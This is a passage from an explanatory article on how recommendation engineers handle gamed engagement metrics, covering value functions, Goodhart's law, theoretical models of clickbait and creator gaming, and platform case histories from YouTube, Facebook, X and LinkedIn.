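# How ranking and recommendation engineers deal with gamed engagement metrics

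## What does a ranking system optimise, and what does gaming it mean?

A ranking system, also called a recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the suggestions on YouTube's home page or the clips on TikTok. Large platforms can hardly do without one because their users follow more sources than they have time to read. Instagram has reported that users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, before it began ranking them. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites that figure in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

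Most of these systems sort mainly by predicted engagement, meaning users' actions on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. Platforms count these actions because they can't directly measure what most people come for, such as a recipe that works or news of a friend. Creators, the people and businesses who post, can see which actions help a post reach more people. Some have found ways to get those actions while offering very little, and a common one is to tell readers to "comment YES". Engineers' options for dealing with this depend on how the software ranks items.

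### From opening the app to the finished feed

When someone opens the app, the platform holds far more items than its best model could score in time. The software therefore starts with retrieval, also called candidate generation, which quickly and roughly narrows them to a few hundred. Narayanan explains that retrieval can be inaccurate because it only has to pick items, not order them.

A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to click, comment on, share or hide each candidate, among other actions. It learns to do this from records of past behaviour, roughly by generalising from how similar users engaged with similar posts. A formula called the value function combines the estimates into one score per item, and the software sorts by that score. Finally, the software adjusts the list as a whole to spread out posters and topics, because a user who often likes one account would otherwise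 get a screen full of its posts.

Meta lists four steps for ranking posts from friends, Pages and Groups in Facebook's main feed. The system gathers the posts it could show, processes thousands of signals about the posts and the person, makes predictions (Meta has more than 100 models for this), and computes a "relevance score". It adds recommended posts from strangers after the scoring, and then advertisements. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated on 19 June 2026, describes much the same process for the short-video feed. A lightweight model picks roughly 10 to 100 reels, and further models predict, among other things, how long the user will watch each one, whether they will finish it, and whether they will hide it or ask to see less like it.

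X, formerly Twitter, follows the same plan. According to the notes to its published code, X draws candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from a global pool. A transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) predicts engagement with each post, and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. The release dated 15 May (X, 2026) added code that runs the whole sequence. The company's older repository, *the algorithm*, used a "light ranker" and a "heavy ranker" for the corresponding stages.

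X ranks posts from followed accounts and strangers in one list, while Facebook's main feed scores posts from connected accounts first and adds posts from strangers later. Reels applies measures against problematic content at about the stage of the first cut. The main feed's final ordering uses a prediction of whether a post is problematic, along with predictions of comments and shares.

### The value function

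The fullest public account of how platforms build the score comes from Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. It grew out of a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven major platforms. The core of the score, they report, is typically a linear combination of engagement predictions:

score(user, item) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

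Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. An unwelcome action, such as hiding a post, gets a negative weight. Full systems often add hundreds of terms or change the weights with the context. Most of the machine learning goes into predicting the probabilities, but people at Facebook set the weights in its 2018 formula by hand.

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, in 2023. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the weights were missing from the code. Engineers adjust them so often that the company stores them separately, and the published file had already changed once by the time he wrote. X released working weights again on 13 August 2026, and the headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is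 worth 40 times a like"), is based on them. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model's help, reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" changed from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September. This is one outsider's reading of the code, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but frequent change is consistent with what Narayanan described.

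An invented example shows what such a formula does. Suppose a platform uses

score = pClick + 5 pComment + 10 pShare

and three posts compete for the top of one user's feed.

| Post | pClick | pComment | pShare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful guide | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25 |
| "Comment YES" post | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.06 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.51 |
| Friend's photo | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.12 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.27 |

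The "comment YES" post comes first by a wide margin. It is engagement bait, meaning content designed to draw clicks, comments or shares that its substance would not attract. It has the lowest chance of a click among the three and half the guide's chance of a share, but comments supply 0.40 of its 0.51 points.

Every prediction in the table may be accurate. If 8% of such users really do type "YES", more training data would only make the system more certain to rank the bait first. The problem is the weight of 5 on comments, which turns a prediction that a user will comment into a reason to show them the post. With a weight of 1, the guide would rank first at 0.21, ahead of the bait at 0.19 and the photo at 0.15.

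Reach depends on what else is competing and on how early viewers react, so a score of 0.51 does not mean twice the audience of a score of 0.25. When Twitter's code turned out to multiply the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, which only the company could measure.

### Why platforms use engagement at all

A company that runs a feed wants revenue and returning users, but neither goal helps the software choose between a guide and a photo at a particular moment. If a user stops visiting in March, no record shows which of January's several thousand posts began to bore them. Engagement is useful because it can be measured immediately for each post, and even ignoring a post provides information.

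Engagement data is also plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves more than half a million records. He quotes YouTube researchers who said in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-ups or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on views.

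Ranking systems predict engagement well enough across millions of people to find what will be popular and to match niche posts with the few people who want them. But their predictions for one person and one post are poor. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only slightly over 5%.

Engagement matters to companies mainly because it helps retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence for this strong. In long-running experiments, users given roughly chronological feeds spent less time on the platform and returned less. Some kinds of engagement help retention more than others. The workshop's participants reported that effort and intent matter, so a long comment is a better sign than a short one, and a repost with text is better than one without. This is a fair reason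 to weight a comment above a click. It also explains why creators ask readers to "comment YES", which takes almost no effort but still counts as a comment in the ranking formula.

It is hard to determine how much more a comment should count. Finding the weights that maximise retention by experiment would require many large, long tests, and in practice a platform can try only a small share of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use give more precise estimates, but these have a bias that is hard to remove, because users and sessions with many comments differ in other ways from those with few. Cunningham and colleagues say there is no consensus on the best method. A weight of 5 in a real value function is therefore likely to rest on judgement as well as measurement.

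### Four senses of "maximise"

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which the common claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could be true. They call the second a "holdback" objective. A holdback, more commonly called a holdout, is a random group of users from whom the platform withholds a change for months or years to measure the change's long-run effect.

| Level | What people use it for | Typical measures |
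|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judging a whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see content that breaks the rules |
| Holdout goal | Judging a team's work over 6 to 12 months, against users who did not get the new features | Change in daily active users, impressions (items shown) or quality |
| Launch criterion | Deciding whether to release one change, usually after 1 to 2 weeks of testing | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
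| Value function | Ordering the items for one user | pClick, pQuality |

"Quality" here means a score for an item that is the same for every viewer and for which higher is clearly better or clearly worse, such as a spam score. Both quality and engagement can appear at all four levels. A company may well sort by predicted engagement but care about it only as a way to get users to return. Its critics and its spokespeople can then both be right, because they are describing different levels in the table.

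Each level is a proxy for the one above it. Engineers choose value-function weights to pass launch tests, and they run launch tests to predict the holdout result, which matters because it bears on the company's goals. The lower levels give faster but less informative results. In the invented example, a team that raises the comment weight to 5 would see comments go up within days, and the change might well pass a two-week test. If users slowly tire of typing "YES", only the holdout has much chance of detecting it.

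Meta describes its overall goal as an app that is valuable to people in the long term, and concedes that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of whether a post is valuable. Daily active users are also an imperfect gauge of what users value, because people return to things they would rather use less.

### Goodhart's law, and two ways for a proxy to fail

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of something that matters but is hard to measure. The classic warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities, gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be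 a good measure."

In ranking, the law covers two failures with different causes. One is a failure of selection, which can happen without bad intent. Among a few hundred candidates, the proxy will overrate some, such as a photo with an ambiguous caption that makes people comment to ask what it shows, or a video that people replay because the sound is poor. Sorting by the proxy moves those items to the top.

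Suppose an item's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve. On average, half of an item's lead over the average score is value and half is error. The best-scoring of 10 candidates will overstate its value by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best-scoring of 500 by about 2.1. The winner among 500 is still better on average than the winner among 10, so sorting helps in this mild case, but by less than the scores suggest, and the gap widens as the number of candidates grows. If the error tends to be largest on the worst items, sorting can do harm.

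The other failure occurs when creators change what they make in response to the proxy. Say the creator of the useful guide sees the bait doing well and adds a line asking readers to comment "YES" for a checklist. The guide's chance of a comment rises from 0.01 to 0.07, and its score from 0.25 to 0.55. It now ranks above the bait, though it is no more useful than before. Once enough creators do the same, the platform can infer very little about a post from whether people comment on it. This is the collapse that Goodhart had in mind. In the old data, posts with many comments were worth reading, but that pattern held only until creators had a reason to get comments by other means.

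The distinction affects how engineers can fix the problem. They can study a selection failure on the posts they already have, find where the score differs from the value, and correct the score. When creators respond to the formula, a correction that fits last month's posts may not fit next month's, because the correction itself changes what people post. As a rough test, any problem that would remain if the set of posts stayed fixed is a selection failure.

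Gaming is part of the creators' response. It means raising a metric without providing what the metric was meant to indicate. A cook who ends a recipe with "what do you use instead of butter?" raises the comment count but is not gaming it. Meta's listed predictions include the chance that a post will spark a back-and-forth discussion, and a thread about butter is one. A post that gets four hundred people to type "YES" raises the count without starting a discussion. Many posts fall in between, and for those a platform has to decide what it wanted from comments. Viewers can also game a ranking. The workshop's participants described users who report or block posts to push them down in other people's feeds.

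Some companies hope to limit gaming by keeping parts of the system private. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026) that X withheld the models that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not study them. Meta deliberately says little about its signals for problematic content for the same reason. Narayanan does not think the risk of gaming counts against openness in principle, since engineers can detect gaming and make a formula harder to exploit, though he adds that this takes staff. Secrecy may also do little to protect engagement weights, because creators who post daily and watch their view counts can work out for themselves that comments help.

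Employees face the same pressure. A team whose yearly goal is to increase comments can meet it by improving conversations, but it is quicker to enlarge the comment box and give comments more weight in the ranking. The number of comments then rises without any outsider gaming the system, and users are no better off.

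## Why is highly engaging content so often worse?

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, which included staff from several platforms, many participants said that quality scores and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, strongly enough to cause important problems in ranking, though not everywhere. Random noise can't produce a negative correlation, since a merely noisy measure of value would still tend to put better-than-average posts at the top of a feed. Something must make poor content more engaging than good content, or let creators turn engagement into something users don't benefit from. Theorists have built models in which the problem comes from dishonest publishers, users' own impulses, or ordinary competition between creators.

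### Headlines that readers can't check

Readers have to judge a headline before they know whether the story is true. Suppose each headline has an appeal s, the value of a click to the reader if the story is true. A false story is worth nothing. Honest publishers print only true stories, so they have a limited supply of headlines at each level of appeal. Dishonest publishers want only clicks and can freely invent any headline. Readers can't tell the two kinds of publisher apart, but they have learned how often headlines at each level of appeal turn out to be false. The more value readers expect from a headline, the more of them click.

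Let π(s) be the share of headlines with appeal s that are true. A click on one of them is worth s × π(s) on average. If one level of appeal offered readers more than another, it would also draw more clicks, and dishonest publishers would move there. Their false headlines would then lower the true share until the advantage disappeared. In equilibrium, when no publisher can gain by switching, every level that dishonest publishers use must therefore offer readers the same expected value. Call that value k. Then

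s × π(s) = k, so π(s) = k/s.

When s is below k, all headlines are true, because even a fully trusted headline would gain a liar less than they could get elsewhere. Nearly all are still true when s is just above k, but half are false at s = 2k and three-quarters are false at s = 4k.

The value of k depends on the number of false headlines. Suppose honest headlines are spread evenly between s = 0 and s = 4, and there is one false headline for every four true ones. The formula implies (s − k)/k false headlines for each true one at appeal s, and k must be 2 for these to add up to the assumed total. False headlines make up a fifth of all headlines, a third of those above k, and half of the most appealing ones. If the number of false headlines doubles, k drops to about 1.5 and the false share at the top rises to 62%.

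Readers in this model discount appealing headlines by exactly the right amount, but they still lose out because a true story worth 4 gets no more clicks than a story worth 2. Better click prediction doesn't help, because all headlines above k have the same click rate. A feed that sorts by clicks picks first from those headlines, which include all the lies. To do better, it needs some separate evidence about truth.

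The result depends on the assumptions that lying carries no penalty, the supply of honest headlines is fixed, and sources have no reputation. A newspaper that prints a false front page may sell fewer copies next month, and readers who recognise its name can take that risk into account. The model fits best when a link comes from a source the reader has never heard of. It doesn't apply to a joke or a photograph of a sunset, because the reader can see all of it at once.

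### Moreish content

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a model in which nobody lies and the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. The platform still fails, because it infers what people want from what they do. The paper compares it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away.

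Each user has an impulsive self ("system 1") and a thoughtful self ("system 2"). When an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides. Kleinberg and colleagues treat only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine a session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
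- W is what the same moment would be worth away from the platform.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that system 2 wants to continue.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks system 1.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once it has had enough, system 1 continues for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs the user W and gives nothing back. So

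expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't open the app at all. With v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the numbers are:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

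A team that tracked only session length would think it was doing well until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises session length gives the user zero net value.

Session length doesn't show which quantity has changed. If the platform in the example raises the span to 0.9 and keeps p at 0, the average session grows to 10 items and its value to 20. If it raises p to 0.83 instead, the session also grows to 10 items, but its value falls to 5. Moreishness can also benefit the user. Suppose moreish items are somewhat more valuable, so that v̄ rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user is then best off with p at about 0.55. Session length and value both rise up to that point, but beyond it sessions keep getting longer while their value falls.

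Whenever the most engaging feed differs from the best one, either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. A long series of instructional videos in place of one short one would be an example of the latter. Engagement is a reasonably safe guide if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. More exactly, suppose p never exceeds a, v̄ always lies within b of some v₀, and the user's best feed gives sessions of T items. Choosing the feed by engagement then costs the user at most

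2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a).

With a and b both 0.05, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, that is about 0.66 out of a possible value of roughly 10.

The model assumes that items don't get systematically better or worse during a session and that past use doesn't change users' tastes, unlike in models of addiction. It also assumes that users know roughly what a visit is worth to them. This last assumption favors platforms, since users who underestimate how long they will scroll would keep coming back even when their visits leave them worse off.

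Creators play no part here, so the failure lies in how items are selected. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse, because a feed of reliably popular items can hide niche items that a few users would love.

### Creators who choose both quality and gaming

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators respond to the ranking. Two or more of them compete, and each makes one post with some amount of quality x and some amount of gaming g. In the paper's simplest example, based on Twitter, everything is linear:

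- Engagement, if the user reads the post, is x + g.
- The cost to the creator is x + γg, with γ at least 0 and below 1.
- The value to the user is x − g/t + α.

Here γ is the effort a unit of gaming takes, and gaming always raises engagement with less effort than quality does. t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is the value of a post made with no effort.

All creators choose x and g at the same time and pay their costs. A user then arrives. The platform rules out posts that would have negative value for this user and recommends the most engaging of the rest, which the user reads. That post's creator receives 1, and the others receive nothing.

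Creators start with gaming because it takes less effort than quality. Once a post's value to the user has fallen to zero, any further gaming would disqualify the post unless the creator adds 1/t units of quality for each unit of gaming. Posts beyond that point therefore lie on the line x = g/t − α, along which quality and gaming rise together. The model predicts posts like a carefully researched documentary with a lurid thumbnail. Creators choose their place on the line at random, since a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality never falls as gaming rises across the posts in an equilibrium, provided that users are identical and gaming takes some effort. With several types of user, each type has its own rising curve, and the overall correlation may not be positive.

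This means that the most engaging posts in the model also have the highest quality. "Quality" here is only the useful effort in a post, and along the line gaming cancels out all of its benefit to the user. The result seems to contradict what the workshop's participants reported, but a platform's clickbait score would measure something closer to g, and that score would get worse as engagement rose.

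A small case shows why costlier gaming can lower average quality. Take two creators, with t = 1 and α = 0, so that each unit of gaming needs one unit of quality. A post with quality x then costs (1 + γ)x. No creator will spend more than the prize of 1, so quality can't exceed 1/(1 + γ), and in equilibrium it is spread evenly between 0 and that limit. The user sees the better of two posts, whose average quality is two-thirds of the limit:

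average quality = (2/3) / (1 + γ)

This is 0.67 when gaming is free, 0.44 when γ = 0.5 and close to 0.33 as γ approaches 1. Ranking by quality alone would give 0.67 in all three cases. Every creator still has to game to compete, which leaves them less to spend on quality. The theorem covers any number of creators and any α above −1, but only when all users are identical.

Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform might improve quality by publishing its formula, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. This inference needs some caution because they consider only values of γ below 1. If γ goes above 1 in the same small case, creators stop gaming because improving quality raises engagement with less effort. Average quality, which weaker deterrence had lowered, then returns to 0.67. Making gaming effortless doesn't ensure high quality either if users differ widely.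 With N sufficiently different types of user, the average quality they consume can be as low as 1/N, compared with two-thirds under ranking by quality.

Engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. The simplest case is when gaming is free, users are identical and α, the value to users of a post made without effort, is positive. Under engagement ranking, creators add gaming until their posts are worth nothing to users. Random recommendations don't reward effort, so creators make effortless posts, each worth α. Users are also better off with random recommendations for any γ below 1. If α is zero or negative, both systems leave users with nothing, and with two types of user, either system can be better for users. When there are many very different types of user, each creator can hope to win only a small group and so invests little. Ranking by quality can then produce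 more engagement than ranking by engagement.

Platforms' long-running experiments have shown that users with chronological feeds return less often. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the experiments changed the feeds of only some viewers, and creators kept posting for everyone else's ranked feed. A stronger objection is that in the model, both the platform and the user know a post's value before the user reads it, but someone who has seen only the headline doesn't know that value.

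Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the link between gaming and quality in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They used readers' ratings of how angry a tweet's author was as a proxy for gaming, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Both correlations are weak. They are also hard to interpret because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so anger could produce the same data simply by attracting likes.

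### Facebook's findings and the newer audits

Much of the evidence from inside platforms concerns Facebook, and Cunningham and colleagues bring it together. In 2019 an internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under the company's own Feed Unified Scoring System. Another analysis that year found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. These "troll farms" mainly reposted material that had already attracted a lot of engagement, so they benefited from other people's work with almost no effort.

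The Integrity Institute, a non-profit of platform safety workers, later checked the lists of the 20 most-viewed posts and links that Facebook released over 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% of the posts failed at least one basic test, because the account was anonymous, the content was unoriginal, a spammy network had spread it, or the post broke Facebook's rules. These figures are striking, but they don't establish a correlation without the failure rate among ordinary posts. The Facebook evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Jeff Allen carried out both of the 2019 analyses and is now at the Integrity Institute and a co-author of the workshop paper.

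The best recent evidence comes from outside the companies. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that a user's links to lower-quality news sites consistently attracted more engagement than the same user's links to better ones. Comparing posts by the same user removes the effect of differences in follower counts and posting habits, as ScienceBlog explains. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for political slant, according to PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news*. High-quality news still received more engagement in total because people shared far more of it.

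On X, low-quality links also got more views, but the gap in views was smaller than the gap in engagement. Readers were apparently more likely to react to a low-quality link when they saw one, so extra exposure can't explain the whole difference in engagement. The sample also included Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, as a rough control. Part of the engagement gap seems to come from what people react to, though ranking may widen it.

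Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) found larger gaps in data collected in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation received about 10 times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with similar followings, up from about 4 times in the first measurement earlier in 2025. On YouTube, the figure rose from about 8.5 to about 11. LinkedIn was the only platform without a significant gap, according to the Social Science Research Council.

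Science Feedback's ratios compare different accounts, so they also reflect differences in topic, style and how often people post. Only LinkedIn supplied the random sample the researchers asked for, so they relied on search functions and outside tools for Facebook, Instagram and X. The ratios point in the same direction as Mosleh and colleagues' result, but a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that a falsehood is 10 times as engaging as a truth.

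Some studies find no link between engagement and quality, rather than a negative one. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said they preferred high-quality sources but engaged with high- and low-quality sources about equally.

### How a feed can create the correlation

Data from a working feed can show a negative correlation between engagement and quality that doesn't exist in the full pool of available posts. In a pool of 400 posts, with 100 in each combination of engaging or dull and good or poor, engagement and quality are unrelated. A feed that rewards both will show the 300 posts that are engaging, good or both, and drop the 100 that are dull and poor. Among the 300 posts that users see, every poor post is engaging, but only half of the good ones are. An analyst who sees only those 300 would conclude that poor content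 is more engaging.

Most large platforms penalise low quality, so this problem affects much of the internal evidence. It isn't clear whether Facebook's 2019 comparison of predicted engagement with quality covered all available posts or only those that users saw. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that participants still thought the underlying relationship was often negative. Some participants could presumably examine posts that their feeds had not shown.

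The same penalties complicate comparisons between feeds. Two studies found more low-quality content in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, but the ranked feeds already included quality terms, so the studies can't show what ranking by engagement alone would do. Mosleh and colleagues' result is less exposed to this problem because they started from the links people posted rather than the links a feed displayed. If platforms demoted some of the low-quality links, those links would have received less engagement, making the gap look smaller than it is.

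### Low-quality content and sensitive content

People who work at platforms distinguish two kinds of content that engagement ranking tends to favour. Low-quality content, such as clickbait, scams, copied posts and links to pages full of advertisements, gives people less than they were led to expect, like the false headlines in the publishers' model. Sensitive content includes nudity, abuse, hate speech and fiercely partisan politics, and may be exactly what its viewers expected.

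Low-quality content tends to drive users away, but slowly. Facebook kept fewer quality terms in the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. The terms against clickbait and ad-filled pages mattered most. YouTube found a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout group.

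Platforms that demote sensitive content have often lost some retention as well as engagement, although this claim rests more on insiders' accounts than on published figures. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Companies limit such material partly on principle and partly because advertisers, regulators and the press object to it.

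Several recent studies suggest why engagement favours worse content. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's ranking showed users more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to the other political side than a chronological feed did. Active users may also have too much influence on everyone else's feed. In the experiments behind *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), people with more extreme views engaged more actively, which pushed extreme articles up the list for more moderate readers. A personalised ranking that rewarded engagement raised clicks on extreme content by about 20% compared with a neutral ranking. The researchers changed both features together, so that figure doesn't separate their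 effects. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users and attributed the mismatch between the feed and users' stated values to tensions within engagement.

Better retention doesn't prove that sensitive content is good for the people who see it. In the two-selves example, the user kept opening the app while the value of a session fell from 10 to 1, and retention would not have dropped until the user quit. Retention is also a poor measure of harm to others, such as the target of an abusive post that thousands of people enjoyed.

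Misinformation belongs partly to both categories. It is false, so it should eventually disappoint those who believe it, but much of it confirms political views they already hold. A team that demotes it can't assume users will return more often as a result.

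## What happens when a gamed signal is replaced?

When creators learn to game a signal, engineers can replace it with an action that is harder to fake or a better guide to what users value. Large platforms have done this several times since 2012. Each time, creators could then try to game the new signal, and the experiments that measured the effect on viewers mostly couldn't detect how creators responded.

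### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

In early 2012, YouTube users could post a video as a response to another video, and YouTube gave these responses so much weight that they appeared almost automatically at the top of its suggestions. YouTube also paid the makers of popular videos. Some women, soon known as "reply girls", began posting short responses to whatever was popular. They usually wore a low-cut top in the thumbnail and said little about the original video. One reportedly earned about $100 for a typical response and close to $1,000 for some of the more popular ones.

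Many viewers clicked and then pressed "dislike". That helped the videos, because the software counted a dislike as engagement and ranked them higher.

In March 2012, YouTube began recommending fewer of the videos that people clicked on and soon left, and announced that it would focus more on time watched. The best-known reply girl worried that this would "kill almost every reply channel", which was the intended effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe the wider change that year as a move from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. YouTube reported that clicks fell at first and that retention rose in the long run. This is the company's own account and covers the whole site, so we can't tell from it how much of the decline in reply videos came from the new formula and how much from viewers, who had also begun to ignore them.

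Watch time gives little reward to a video that wins clicks and then disappoints, because a viewer who leaves after five seconds adds only five seconds. But a creator can still delay the answer that the title promised, or stretch a two-minute explanation to twelve minutes. Watch time also rewards anything lurid enough to hold attention. When YouTube later lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, total watch time dipped for a while, so the new signal had apparently been favouring them, at least in the short term. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that YouTube also came to rely more on likes and dislikes to curb clickbait titles.

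### Facebook's reactions and "meaningful social interactions"

When Facebook added emoji reactions such as "love", "wow" and "angry", it gave each five times the weight of a like. There was a case for the higher weight, since picking a reaction takes slightly more effort than pressing "like", and participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop listed reactions among the actions that do more for retention. But internal evidence cited by Milli and colleagues linked the high weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

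A formula that rewards both reactions and shares could also partly count the same angry response twice. In a 2021 analysis of Mexican news articles on Facebook, more emoji reactions were associated with 10% to 21% more shares, and the link was strongest for anger.

In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its feed's ranking weights around "meaningful social interactions". It wanted more exchanges between people and less passive scrolling, a broader aim than stopping a single trick. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned that the new weights helped divisive posts go viral and so encouraged publishers to make them. A leaked Facebook document reported that political parties in the European Union felt the change had forced them to be more negative, which led them to take more extreme policy positions. Publishers and parties had an interest in complaining, but they were also describing their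 own behaviour, which Facebook's experiments on users were poorly suited to measure.

Those experiments found very little effect on users. In a 2018 holdout test, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Its effects on whether people found the feed relevant, or thought it showed them the people who mattered to them, were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues take all these results from internal documents.

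None of this contradicts Peretti. If MSI made publishers' and parties' posts angrier, users in the holdout group saw those angrier posts too.

Facebook reversed part of the change in 2021, when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares in the scores of political posts. By then there was good reason to treat politics separately. Workshop participants said the negative link between engagement and quality was stronger for political and health content, and especially strong for posts that had spread through long chains of shares. BuzzFeed had found that half of the most engaged-with Facebook posts about the 2016 American election were misinformation. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content differently from other content.

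Cunningham and colleagues report no measured result of the 2021 removal. The removal applied only to posts that the software recognised as political, so a creator can gain by keeping a post just outside that category. Comments on a recipe that ends with "comment YES" would have kept their full weight.

### Actions that take more effort

A less drastic option is to keep rewarding engagement but give more weight to actions that take effort or show intent. Besides longer comments, the workshop's participants named saving a post, following its author and registering for an event. They chose the actions that best predict retention, but the change should also make gaming harder, because few of the many people who will type "YES" when a stranger asks would write a paragraph.

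Using comment length as a signal protects against gaming only as long as a real reader makes the effort to write the comment. Some LinkedIn users form "engagement pods", agreeing to comment on each other's posts, and others automate their comments. LinkedIn told Social Media Today that it reduces the reach of both when it detects them. Fortune (2026) quoted LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, as saying that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated "slop" comments a day. That figure is the company's own count and includes no estimate of the comments it missed. A language model can write a thoughtful-looking paragraph about as easily as it can write "YES", so a comment's length is now much weaker evidence that somebody cared.

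Some actions that take users more effort are also easy to request. A creator can ask readers to save a post "for later" as easily as to comment on it. Creators could also learn what to ask for from X's published weights, in which a copied link reportedly counted far more than a like.

### Engagement from people who usually disagree

Another approach, called bridging-based ranking, depends on who engages. Suppose a platform divides its users into two equal groups based on their reactions to earlier posts, so that people in different groups usually disagree. Post A gets a like from 30% of viewers in one group and 2% in the other, while Post B gets a like from 12% in both. A wins by 16% to 12% if the platform ranks posts by the average of the two rates, but B wins by 12% to 2% if it uses the lower rate instead.

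Several platforms at the workshop had measured the diversity of the people engaging with an item, and participants generally thought greater diversity was associated with higher quality. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found much higher quality where the audience was politically mixed, with less engagement with bullying comments and more helpful, respectful language. Twitter used this idea in Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. It favours notes that people on both sides of a dispute rate well, and Twitter's researchers found that these notes scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information. Facebook reported in 2022 that the same principle works for negative reactions, because accounts that annoyed a wide range of people tended to post low-quality content.

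Bridging stops a party's supporters from raising its posts by liking them all, and it makes fake accounts harder to use because they would need a believable history of disagreeing with each other. It does much less about ordinary engagement bait, because people of all political views will comment "YES" on a photo of a dog. It can also penalise a good post that matters to only one group. The best evidence so far is about comments and correction notes, and ranking those is a much smaller task than ranking a whole feed.

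### How to choose the weights

All these changes come down to deciding how much each action should count. Milli and colleagues study that choice in a model where two producers compete to be shown first to one user. One producer's item is worth more to the user, on reflection, than the other's. For each type of behaviour, such as a click or a save, the platform's prediction is the sum of four parts:

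prediction = value + bias + noise + gaming

Bias is whatever makes people act for reasons other than value, such as curiosity about a vague title. Each behaviour j then has three properties:

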